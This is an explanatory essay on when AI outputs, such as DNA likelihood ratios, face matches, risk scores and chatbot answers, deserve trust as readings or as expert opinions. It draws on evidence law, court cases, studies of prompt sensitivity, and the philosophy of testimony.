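# When an AI system's output can be trusted as expert judgment rather than as a tool reading

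## What is the difference between a tool reading and an expert opinion?

Courts, hospitals and police forces use two kinds of machine output. Some outputs are readings, such as a temperature or a weight, which people accept once they know that the device works. Others resemble an expert's opinion, because someone equally competent could reasonably have reached a different answer from the same facts. Artificial intelligence has enlarged the second group. Software now estimates whose DNA is in a stain, identifies a face in a photograph, scores the chance that a prisoner will reoffend, and writes explanations of what probably caused an injury. These results often look like readings because they appear as a number or a name on a screen, and the people who receive them have to decide what kind of trust they deserve.

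Much of the thinking on this question comes from the law of evidence, because courts must decide how much weight to give a machine's output and how the other side may challenge it. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, catalogues the ways a machine can lead a jury to a false conclusion, from worn thermometer markings to disputed assumptions in DNA software. Philosophers have approached the question by studying testimony, and psychologists by running experiments on how people take advice.

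### Six outputs, from thermometer to chatbot

A thermometer shows 21 °C. Mercury expands as it warms, the maker has marked the glass to match, and anyone can check the marks against a second thermometer or melting ice. A competent critic can dispute little about the reading except the thermometer's condition and where it hangs. If it hangs in front of an air-conditioning duct, to take Roth's example, it gives the temperature of that spot rather than of the room. On a digital model, a dying battery can make the eights look like sixes. Both sides of a dispute would accept a fix for either fault.

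A breath-alcohol test estimates the alcohol in a person's blood from a breath sample. The instrument analyses the sample with infrared light, and its software converts the result using a "partition ratio", the assumed relation between alcohol in blood and alcohol in breath. Some of the possible errors are like those of a thermometer. If the suspect has vomited too recently, the instrument may pick up alcohol left in the mouth, and the software has to distinguish drinking alcohol from substances such as acetone that look similar in infrared. The ratio raises a different problem, since some defence experts hold that it varies appreciably from person to person. If the software uses 2,100 but a driver's true ratio is 1,900, a reading of 0.080 should have been 0.072. Using one ratio for everybody is therefore a choice, though a modest one. California responded to the argument with a statute that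 makes expert evidence about individual variation irrelevant.

When a stain holds several people's DNA, the software reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the stain than if he did not. A ratio of 10,000 does not mean the odds are 10,000 to one that he contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. Laboratory chemistry and population genetics connect the ratio to the stain, but the ratio also depends on programmers' choices. Roth describes how programmers set the level at which a blip on a graph counts as a genetic marker rather than noise, estimate how often stray contamination occurs, and choose the population used to estimate how rare a marker is. For example, a court in Northern Ireland trying a black defendant who has long lived there might do better with the United Kingdom's Afro-Caribbean database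 than with the FBI's African-American one. Competent geneticists can disagree about such settings, and rival programs have given different answers on the same evidence.

In a face search, software compares a photograph, often a frame from a security camera, with a stored gallery and returns the closest faces, each with a similarity score. It uses a network that has learned from many labelled photographs which differences between images matter. Testers can count its errors because two pictures either show the same person or do not. But someone must choose the score at which a candidate becomes a "match", and there is no correct setting. A lower one finds more culprits but also flags more innocent people. A critic can also ask whether the culprit was in the gallery at all, whether the frame was too blurred, and whether the published error rates hold for people of the candidate's sex and skin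 colour. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), a comment from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, cites federal tests of one-to-one face comparison in which false matches were often more than 100 times as frequent for the worst-served demographic group as for the best-served.

A reoffending score puts a person in a band, say 7 out of 10, or gives a percentage. It is based on how many people of similar age, arrest history and so on were later arrested. No instrument could measure reoffending when the score is given, because it has not happened yet. The designers must first decide whether to predict rearrest, reconviction or any new offence, caught or uncaught, and over what period, such as two years or five. Roth adds that scores of this type may entrench bias by including variables that correlate with race. Statistics cannot settle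 whether to leave such a variable out, which might reduce predictive power.

The last example is a chatbot asked what caused a patient's injury. It might answer with a paragraph that names a delayed diagnosis as the most likely cause and gives reasons. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, from the law firm Proskauer, reports that the US judges and lawyers who drafted Rule 707, a proposed federal rule on AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, used a similar example. Theirs was an AI diagnostic report, in a malpractice case, concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis. The chatbot's information about the patient comes from whatever records the user typed or pasted in, and its information about medicine comes from the text on which the developer trained the model. A critic can dispute which records went in, how the user framed the question, which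 other possible causes the answer omits, what "cause" means when several things contributed, and how much confidence "most likely" expresses.

### Where the line falls

The number and weight of contestable judgments grow along this sequence. A contestable judgment is a choice of target, data, assumption, threshold or framing that changes the output and has no single correct setting. A coding error also changes the output, but it isn't a contestable judgment because it has a correct fix, which settles the matter once someone finds the error. Roth mentions an error in DNA software that altered the statistics in several Queensland cases, generally by no more than a factor of ten. The choice of reference population can also shift such a statistic, but an analyst can only give reasons for that choice.

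A reading is an output that people accept because a known, testable process ties it to the quantity it reports. An opinion-like output depends on choices about which competent people could reasonably disagree. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) uses a similar term, "opinion-like evidence", for AI output that amounts to an expert opinion.

Forensic scientists draw a similar line. In ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard, "analysis" means detecting, measuring or comparing the properties of things, and it yields observations. "Interpretation" applies professional judgment, logic and sometimes statistical models to those observations, and it yields opinions. People and machines can each do either one. A person can do analysis by eye, and the part of the standard on interpretation covers opinions that come from a statistical model as well as those that come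 directly from a person. The same device can also need interpretation for one question and not for another, because the standard requires none where the observations directly answer the question. A chemist with a sufficiently selective and sensitive test can simply state that a white powder is cocaine, but has to interpret the result of a cruder test.

The difference is one of degree and depends on how the output is used. A phone's location data works as a reading when the question is which city the phone was in. But weak satellite signals and device settings can make the data less precise, as the American Association for Justice notes, and a critic may fairly challenge it when the question is which side of a street the phone was on. A thermometer's 4 °C is a reading, while the claim that cold killed the man found in the room is an opinion, even if a program prints it directly under the number.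 To show how much use matters, Roth imagines a party offering a printout from the most opaque and biased machine possible only to prove that the ink cartridge worked. A breath test comes close to plain measurement if a legislature defines drunk driving by alcohol in the breath rather than the blood, because the result no longer has to be converted with a partition ratio.

### Simplicity, accuracy and transparency

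The simplicity of a procedure does not determine whether its output is a tool reading or an expert opinion. A paper form that adds two points for each past arrest and one for being under 25 is about as simple as a procedure can be, but its total is still an opinion about the future. The drafters of Rule 707 tried to sort outputs by simplicity, and critics rightly objected. The drafters' August 2025 text, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints, exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments". The American Association for Justice objected that the drafters' examples, thermometers and scales, left surveillance video and banking records in doubt, though courts routinely accept them. In testimony that appears in the U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), Roth argued that even a digital thermometer is not simple, since it is computerised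 and most people could not explain it, while DNA software might pass as simple because it uses well-known statistics. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* described the exemption as widely regarded as unnecessary and vague, and the May 2026 redraft dropped it.

Both readings and opinions can be accurate or inaccurate. A bathroom scale that no longer starts at zero might show everyone as two kilos too heavy, but it still gives readings, because a known process ties the number to the weight and a reference weight will reveal the size of the error. A radiologist whose diagnoses prove right 98 times in 100 is still giving opinions, because a diagnosis may depend on how much importance to give a faint shadow, and a competent colleague can disagree. The track record is a good reason to rely on the radiologist, though it helps less with a patient unlike those in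 the record.

Opacity is the inability of users, and often of developers, to know the steps that led from input to output. People confuse it with opinion more readily in the case of AI, since even the makers of a learned system often cannot explain a particular result. Yet hardly anyone who uses a digital thermometer could describe its circuits, and they can treat its output as a reading because somebody can test it from outside. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, presents a draft note to Rule 707 that leaves room for the same approach to AI, under which a party may overcome the lack of an explanation by using an expert to show how developers trained the system and, for example through validation studies, that it produces few errors. The paper form with its points for arrests hides nothing, and a critic can contest every line of it, for example by arguing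 that an arrest should add one point instead of two. Opacity matters because it makes such contestable judgments hard to find. When training has spread a weighting across billions of numbers, critics cannot easily pick it out and dispute it, so an opaque opinion can pass for a reading much longer than an open one.

### What trusting each involves

Someone who relies on a reading needs to know whether the device works and whether the operator used it properly. The usual evidence that a device works is validation, which means testing it against known answers under conditions like those in which people will use it. Testers can easily neglect those conditions. Roth points out that they often validate DNA software in idealised circumstances, while laboratories rely on it most for degraded or complex samples. Testers may also lack known answers. A tester who mixed the sample can tell whether the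 program has wrongly included an innocent person, but has no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's.

Calibration has two meanings. In measurement science, under the international definition reproduced by the accreditation body IAS (2022), it means comparing what an instrument shows with standards of known value, then using that comparison to turn later indications into results. If a scale shows 52 kg under a 50 kg reference weight and the error is constant, the technician subtracts 2 kg from later readings. For forecasts and opinions, calibration means that stated confidence matches actual frequency, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. A program that gives 200 prisoners a 30% chance of reoffending is well calibrated at that level if about 60 of them do. A well-calibrated program can still be of little use. In a population where 30% reoffend, a program that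 printed "30%" for every prisoner would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a parole board tell one prisoner from another.

Before relying on an opinion, a reader should make these checks and also ask what a sensible patient would ask a doctor. Is the source competent on this question, or only on related ones? What is the conclusion based on, and what does it leave out? Is the source candid about doubts as well as facts? Who will explain the conclusion, and answer for it if it is wrong?

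Candour matters for software too, even though software has no character for dishonesty. Lawyers have traditionally worried about insincerity, ambiguity, bad memory and faulty perception in human sources, and Roth finds a mechanical counterpart for each except memory loss. Volkswagen engineers, for example, deliberately programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. Those figures looked like plain readings, which is a reason to check readings too. Ambiguity is also a problem, since an eyewitness who is "damn sure" may mean 80% while the jury assumes 99%, and a program that prints "most likely" beside a cause of death can be misunderstood in the same way. Roth counts both thermometers and DNA software as sources whose credibility can matter, though their levels of risk are very different.

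Courts have separate procedures to address these concerns. An ordinary witness describes what they saw or heard, under oath and in person, and is then cross-examined by the opposing side, which tries to expose mistakes, gaps and motives. An expert witness has training or experience that the court accepts as a basis for giving opinions on matters beyond ordinary knowledge. Experts may rely on what other people, such as a patient's family, have told them, which ordinary witnesses generally may not repeat. Because experts have this freedom, US judges examine their methods before the jury hears their opinions. A device cannot take an oath or answer questions, and courts have often treated its output much as they would a knife from a crime scene, requiring the party who offers it to show that it is what they claim.

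Jurors can look at a knife and judge it for themselves, but they cannot do that with a likelihood ratio. In a letter that the U.S. Courts published for the January 2026 hearing, the litigator Kaitlyn Stone listed what a court cannot learn when a party offers a machine's opinion without a human expert: which data the process prioritized, which alternatives it rejected, and whether it properly considered the circumstances of the case. The technician who ran the program is a poor substitute for that expert. Furman gives the example of a witness on facial recognition who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Cross-examining that witness would establish which photograph the technician entered and which name the system returned, but nothing about the match threshold, the gallery of photographs searched, or the training data.

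## Where does human judgment enter an AI system's output?

People other than the technician chose the match threshold and the training data, usually long before the case began. Designers decide what the system will estimate, who labels its training examples, and which population those examples cover. They also build in assumptions and set the threshold at which a score counts as a finding. A user then words the question. Chatbot output varies randomly between runs, so someone has to decide how many runs to make and which to report. Any of these choices can change an output, and some can reverse it.

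### Targets, labels and populations

The target, or what the output estimates, may differ from what the user wants to know. A sentencing judge cares about new crimes, but risk scores usually predict arrests, because nobody has a record of undetected crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who commit the same offence have different chances of being recorded as reoffenders.

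In that example police officers supply the labels without intending to, because each arrest records somebody as a reoffender. Other developers pay people to label examples, and competent labellers can disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking regulation prescribed what to do, all 29 markers agreed. On some answers that lacked the decisive citation, the regulation did not settle how much the omission mattered, and the examiners split two to one, with a coherent reading on each side. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently marked as the dissenting examiner did. A developer who picks the model that agrees best with such a panel will therefore build in the majority's reading, and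 users who see only a mark will not know that an examiner dissented.

The choice of which population the data represent can be just as hard to see. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, an opinion on using chatbots to research the meaning of words, US federal appeals judge Newsom (2024) describes asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan." It gave only the sled, though in the American South and Midland the word can also mean a stocking cap. Newsom considered it a serious concern that people in poor or rural communities, who have less access to the internet, may contribute less of the text chatbots learn from.

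### One assumption in a DNA calculation

A simple DNA case shows how much an assumption can matter. At each location that forensic analysts examine, a person has two genetic variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Suppose the suspect has alleles A and B, but the stain shows only A. If he left the stain, B failed to appear, which analysts call drop-out. This can happen when there is very little DNA or it has degraded. Let *d* be the chance that any one allele drops out. Assume that one person left the stain, that there was no contamination, and that A makes up a tenth of the population's alleles at this location.

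If the suspect left the stain, A appeared and B dropped out, which has probability *d*(1 − *d*). If a stranger left it, there are two possibilities. The stranger may have two copies of A, which is true of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the population, and the stain will then show A unless both copies drop out, so the probability is 1 − *d*². Or the stranger may have one A and some other allele, which is true of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the population, and the other allele must have dropped out. Dividing the suspect's probability by the stranger's gives the likelihood ratio:

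LR = *d*(1 − *d*) / [0.01(1 − *d*²) + 0.18*d*(1 − *d*)]

With *d* at 0.05, the ratio is about 2.6, so the stain counts modestly against the suspect. With *d* at 0.01, the ratio is about 0.84, so the stain counts slightly in his favour. The ratio equals 1 when the drop-out chance is about 0.012. If drop-out is very rare, the missing B is hard to explain on the prosecution's account, while the stain could easily have come from a stranger with two copies of A.

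The choice of population can have the same effect. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for a population in which A is twice as common.

| Chance that an allele drops out | Likelihood ratio if A has frequency 0.1 | Likelihood ratio if A has frequency 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

These ratios are small, but DNA software multiplies the ratios from many locations. If ten locations looked like this one, with A at a frequency of 0.1, a drop-out chance of 0.05 would give a combined ratio of about 12,000, and a chance of 0.01 would give about 0.18. Real profiles are more varied, and real programs model drop-out in more detail, for example by accounting for how much DNA each person seems to have left, but they still need a source for the drop-out figure.

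### Two programs and one fingernail sample

In October 2011 somebody strangled a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, a former college soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother. According to the county judge's ruling on the DNA evidence, *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary* (Catena, 2016), analysts excluded Hillary from every sample in the apartment that allowed a comparison, except for a mixture from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand. That mixture held too little information for them to include him or rule him out.

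The state police laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics, the company behind the program TrueAllele. According to Roth, the program's creator, Mark Perlin, reported in 2014 that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match. The prosecution later had John Buckleton, a developer of the rival program STRmix, analyse the same data with STRmix. The developers' account of the case, STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, gives a likelihood ratio of 526,000, or 335,000 at the lower bound after allowing for uncertainty.

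Much of the argument concerned the settings. STRmix needs six that are specific to the laboratory producing the data, but the state police laboratory had never done the validation that would have supplied them. Buckleton used values from other laboratories instead. He set the rate of "drop-in", the chance that a stray allele appears through contamination, at zero. Catena notes that a higher rate would have helped the defendant. Buckleton told the court that this was not best practice, but he believed the program would tolerate slight inaccuracies.

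Buckleton and Perlin also disagreed about the threshold that separates genetic markers from noise. Buckleton ignored peaks below 50 units of fluorescence, the level that the state laboratory had validated. At that level, by STRmix's count, eleven alleles across three repeat tests corresponded to Hillary's and none was left unexplained. In Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA*, Perlin argued that peaks between 30 and 50 units pointed away from Hillary, and that STRmix itself would have excluded him with the threshold at 30. Both men had a commercial interest in the answer. But if Perlin was right, STRmix could have supported either side, depending on the threshold a person chose.

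Judge Catena excluded the STRmix result in August 2016 because the laboratory that produced the data had not validated the program, not because the programs disagreed. He found that STRmix met New York's test for a scientific method, which is general acceptance among scientists. He also excluded a simpler statistic of 39 million, because Buckleton conceded that it could not account for the defendant's missing alleles and was unfair to him. Hillary was acquitted the next month. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), New York's highest court upheld a finding that TrueAllele's method was generally accepted too, including its use of low peaks that other methods treat with caution. A jury therefore cannot use general acceptance to decide which program to believe when the two conflict.

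### Where "high risk" begins

Thresholds also matter when software sorts defendants by risk. *Fingerprints of Injustice* (Butler, 2025) dates American judges' use of such software to 1998. The best-known program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a trial judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the defendant could not see how its developer weighted the factors. The court required written cautions to accompany such scores, including one that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample and that nobody had yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population.

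The same year, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risk more often than white people. The company replied that a high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The two claims are mathematically compatible.

Four quantities are involved. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. They are related by this formula:

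FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and an FNR of 0.35, meaning that it misses 35% of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 people where half reoffend, it flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders. Since they make up 60% of everyone flagged, it also flags about 217 (43%) of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In a second group of 1,000, where 40% reoffend, it flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 (29%) of the 600 others. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but a person who would not have reoffended is much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

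A designer can remove this difference only by creating another. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% while still catching 65% of its reoffenders would raise its predictive value to about 69%, so a high score would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Making the same reduction while keeping the predictive value at 60% would mean missing about 57% of the first group's reoffenders, compared with 35% of the second's. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would avoid the conflict. A parole board that must interpret a score may care most about equal predictive value, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about false positives. A designer can use statistics to compare the options' effects, but choosing between them is a value judgment. The base rates also depend on what the system is designed to predict. If it predicts rearrest, a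 group that police arrest more readily will have a higher base rate even if its members commit no more crimes.

### Asking a chatbot what a word means

With a language model, much of the judgment moves to the user, who decides what to ask. James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline and sought coverage for a resulting claim under an insurance policy that covered "landscaping". Judge Newsom was still unsure whether the word fitted after consulting dictionaries, so his clerk asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning. ChatGPT described changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. They then asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer. The court decided the case on another ground, because Snell had denied on his insurance application that he did any work on playground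 equipment.

Newsom proposed chatbots only as an aid alongside dictionaries. He later decided that the general question, about meaning, had been better than the second, which asked the chatbot to apply that meaning to the facts. He regarded applying it as a judge's work. He advised judges to try several wordings and models, and to report their prompts and the range of answers.

A loaded question can distort an AI system's answer. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, cites an example from Peter Lauwers, an appeal judge who chairs the committee behind the province's draft rules. Lauwers said that asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues would give a materially different result from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The second prompt assumes that the employee is unproductive,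 and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell. Under the draft rules, the judge would decide whether a party must disclose its prompts.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to the assumption behind Newsom's method that a disputed word has one correct meaning for a model to find. If ordinary people disagree about whether a trampoline is landscaping, a chatbot that answers yes hides the disagreement without resolving it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, question Newsom's main reason for trusting chatbots, which is that they learn from a vast amount of everyday language. They suspect that a model asked about meaning draws mostly on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries and online discussions, rather than on how people use them.

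Purushothama and colleagues also tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged, putting each dispute to each model in nine phrasings. Some changes were tiny, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". Others changed the question to whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed that he was. All nine phrasings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With one large model, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by more than 40 percentage points.

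That result overstates the problem for a judge with a good chatbot. Many people would also be confused by a question that asks whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome phrasings, only a third of the items had unanimous verdicts. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 disputes. It was still an imperfect guide to what ordinary people thought. With its best phrasing, and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the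 policy applied, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

More recent tests look for the kind of slant that Lauwers described. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) turned 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and robotics into more than 54,000 questions, varying the phrasing but not the facts. In one situation, a customer wants to sue a national chain and asks which office to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", but a model might answer yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" Testing nine open models, Kim and colleagues found that a model could have high average accuracy and still answer every phrasing correctly in almost no situations. This standard is severe, because each situation with yes-or-no questions had at least 54 versions, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right in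 only about 6% of situations. It is still relevant when a party to a lawsuit can keep rephrasing a question until they get the answer they want.

Some kinds of rewording change a model's answers more than others. In *Framing Matters* (2026), retelling the story in value-laden terms flipped answers about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing it did, while telling it more vividly had no extra effect. Some commercial models seem to resist loaded wording better. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used pairs of questions on political topics, one worded to favour a position and the other to oppose it, and counted how often a model took opposite sides. Three closed-source models did so less often than seven open-weight ones under every scoring method. However, the closed-source models' rate ranged from 0.6% to 11.3% depending on which judge scored the answers, so measuring bias also involved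 a contestable judgment.

### Asking the same question twice

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable word.

Newsom ran into this variation a few months after *Snell*. In *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024), his court upheld a longer sentence for a robber because he had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Newsom agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote a separate opinion on what the phrase ordinarily means. He asked the chatbot Claude about it twice and was unsettled when the second answer differed slightly from the first, since a printed dictionary does not change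 within seconds. He then asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but all treated physical restraint as requiring bodily contact or some object or device. Newsom found the variation reassuring, because a survey of ordinary people would also produce slightly different answers around a common core.

Running a chatbot ten times is only partly like surveying ten people, because all ten answers come from the same model and any bias in its training will affect all of them. If a chatbot classifies a trampoline as landscaping in nine runs out of ten, this does not show that nine people in ten would agree. Repeating a question in the same words also does not show how much the answer depends on the wording.

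Newsom's definitions may also have been an easy case, since slightly different definitions of "restrained" may do no harm. Blair-Stanek and Van Dur​me (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put together 500 hard questions from real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, sometimes changed the winner when asked the same question again, even at a temperature of zero, so at least one answer had to be wrong. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reviewing earlier research, cites inconsistent answers from some models on up to half the questions.

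Choosing a model is also a judgment. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on AI judging, partly to see whether sympathy for a party would influence the decision. The original model had shown no such effect, but half of the newer models that could process the full case papers did. A lawyer with a sympathetic client would therefore have a reason to prefer some models to others.

### Which choices can a standard settle?

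An agreed standard can turn an opinion into a reading when testing can show what the setting should be. To measure drop-out, for example, a laboratory can prepare samples from known people, using the small amounts of DNA found in real cases, and count how often alleles go missing. The *d* in the formula is then a measured property of that laboratory's process instead of an analyst's estimate. The accreditation rules that Catena quotes require tests on mixtures from known contributors, and a procedure specific enough for different analysts in the same laboratory to reach the same conclusion. If the state police laboratory had done this work for STRmix, Buckleton would have had far fewer settings to choose.

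Roth recounts that critics nicknamed the early Breathalyzer "Dial-a-Drunk" because a police officer had to set its baseline by hand before each test. Many American states now limit which machines police may use and enforce rules for operating them, which leaves the officer much less room to influence the result.

For other choices, no test could show which setting is correct, but people can still agree on a convention. Laboratories could report a DNA ratio for several populations, or only the ratio most favourable to the defendant. Courts could require a fixed number of chatbot runs, using several wordings agreed before anyone sees an answer, and require every result to be disclosed. Such rules would make it harder to pick a convenient answer and would let the other side repeat the process. They would not turn the answer into a tool reading, because a chatbot can give the same mistaken answer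 to an agreed question every time.

Balancing the kinds of error in a risk score is even harder. A legislature could set one threshold for every court and decide which error rates must be equal across groups. Defendants would then at least face the same rule, made by people voters can remove. But the score would still be a contestable prediction about a person's future.

Rule-makers can sometimes settle a dispute by replacing a question of judgment with one that can be measured, as a legislature does when it defines drunk driving by alcohol in the breath. The Thai examiners' disagreement would end if the regulation stated how to mark an answer that omits the decisive citation, because the regulator has the authority to decide what earns a mark. Snell's policy did not define "landscaping". If an insurer listed the work it covered, a judge or a chatbot would have much less to interpret.

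## Is believing an AI more like reading an instrument or like taking someone's word?

Someone who believes a thermometer relies on a device, while someone who believes a friend relies on what philosophers call testimony, which means learning something by accepting what another person says. A chatbot is a machine, like a thermometer, but it answers in sentences, as a friend does. If it is a kind of instrument, a good record of accuracy might be all a user needs in order to believe it. If it is a kind of speaker, the user may also have to ask whether it is sincere, what its reasons are and who takes responsibility for the answer.

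### Is testimony itself a kind of instrument?

The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that knowledge from testimony is a form of knowledge from instruments. Freiman (2023) explains the argument in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*. Nobody can look directly into another person's mind, so a listener has to use language as an instrument to learn what a speaker thinks. Most people know as little about how language does this as they do about how their satnav works. In both cases the source must be reliable, and the user needs a sensible reason to think it is, such as good past results or a recommendation. On this view, it would hardly matter whether a chatbot is a speaker, because users would only need to know how often it is right and on which topics.

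Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that if testimony gave knowledge only because it is generally reliable, it would give none, since people say many false things. This objection is weaker than it looks because the line they quote from Sosa is about whether a speaker's words reveal what the speaker thinks, which they can do even when the speaker is wrong. A listener can also consider how reliable a particular speaker is on a particular subject, rather than how reliable people are in general.

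They also object that no instrument is perfectly reliable. Even standard time comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, because each ticks at a slightly different pace and experts have to recalibrate any that drift. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, replies that someone who sees 1:55:06 on a clock normally believes only that it is about 1:55, and a small error doesn't undermine that belief. Iizuka argues that an instrument needs to be stable. Someone who knows that a clock runs ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it, but not from a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

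Stephen Wright, replying to Sosa in 2014, points out that speakers know things and instruments do not, so people can coherently take attitudes to a speaker that they cannot take to an instrument (quoted in Freiman and Miller). You can resent a friend who tells you the wrong train time because she couldn't be bothered to check, and she can apologise, but it makes no sense to resent a stopped clock. Wright concludes that reliability cannot fully explain why people may believe what others tell them.

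The step from attitudes to reasons for belief is doubtful. Resentment comes after the mistake, and it does not show that you had a different kind of reason to believe the train time beforehand. Trust could matter earlier, because a friend who knows you are relying on her has a reason to take care. But trust then works by making her answer more likely to be right, which Sosa could also count as reliability.

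Sanford Goldberg distinguishes relying on an instrument from relying on a person by whose conduct affects the belief's justification. In Freiman and Miller's example, Sam takes his daughter's temperature and sees 38.2 °C, then asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and she says it is. Goldberg holds that Sam's reliance on the thermometer is only as good as his own grounds for it, such as its track record or the maker's reputation. Sam's belief about the clinic also depends on Penny's conduct. If she was guessing, the belief loses some of its justification, even though Sam did nothing wrong. Goldberg later accepted that the standards manufacturers follow give users legitimate expectations of their instruments. But a manufacturer vouches for the thermometer in general, while Penny vouches for one particular statement.

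Freiman and Miller answer with the example of a constable on patrol who wonders how his wife is. A paperboy, a woman on a balcony and a neighbour pass the question along to her and shout back her answer, "She's fine." The three messengers vouch only for passing the message on correctly, not for the message itself, so people can act as instruments too. But the chain ends with the wife, who knows how she is. When a chatbot composes a new sentence, nobody has considered that sentence before it reaches the screen, and the chatbot's makers vouch at most for the system. By Goldberg's test, a chatbot therefore counts as an instrument, like a thermometer, and its users have to find their own grounds for relying on it.

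### What could justify trust in deep learning?

Such grounds are harder to find for a learned system than for a thermometer. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, considers deep learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights in a many-layered network until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. He accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting such systems, but he examines the familiar explanations of what justifies that trust and rejects each.

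Developers test a model on examples held back from training. Duede argues that a good score on this test supports trust in the model only on data like the test data. Training can produce many models with equally good scores that behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification. For example, two networks might each identify 95% of pneumonia cases in a hospital's test X-rays, one by relying on features of the lungs and the other by relying on a label that this hospital puts on films of its sickest patients. Only the first will work at the next hospital. Because the models are opaque, testers often cannot tell which of the equal scorers to discard. Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set can miss kinds of case that will later turn up.

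People trust physical instruments because a causal process links them to the world. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation passing through a gas knocks loose an electron, which knocks loose others until there is enough charge to detect. Under the right conditions, this happens whether or not anyone understands it. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of how lenses bend light, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before modern chemistry. A deep-learning model also needs a physical computer, but its output depends on a mathematical function that someone with enough time could compute by hand, and no law of nature makes that function match the world.

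Duede allows that many instruments combine physical and theoretical processes, but says each process needs its own justification. This applies even to the many AI systems that start from a sensor. In a face search, light from a face causes the pixels in the photograph. The physics of cameras is a reason to trust the pixels, but it doesn't justify the step from pixels to a name.

Theoretical instruments, such as computer simulations, have a different justification. To predict how a double pendulum will swing, a program solves the equations of motion in tiny time steps. Nobody can check every step, but physicists know the equations, and mathematicians know why the approximation works and when it fails. Engineers know the arithmetic of a deep-learning model, in which each layer passes weighted sums to the next, but they do not know what general rules the arithmetic carries out or where those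 rules stop applying.

That leaves experts, whom people trust for having good reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, since they are reasons to think a good proof exists. They are enough for the physicist only because somebody can examine the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that a deep-learning model has reasons for its outputs, but if nobody can inspect them, the model's reputation has no such backing.

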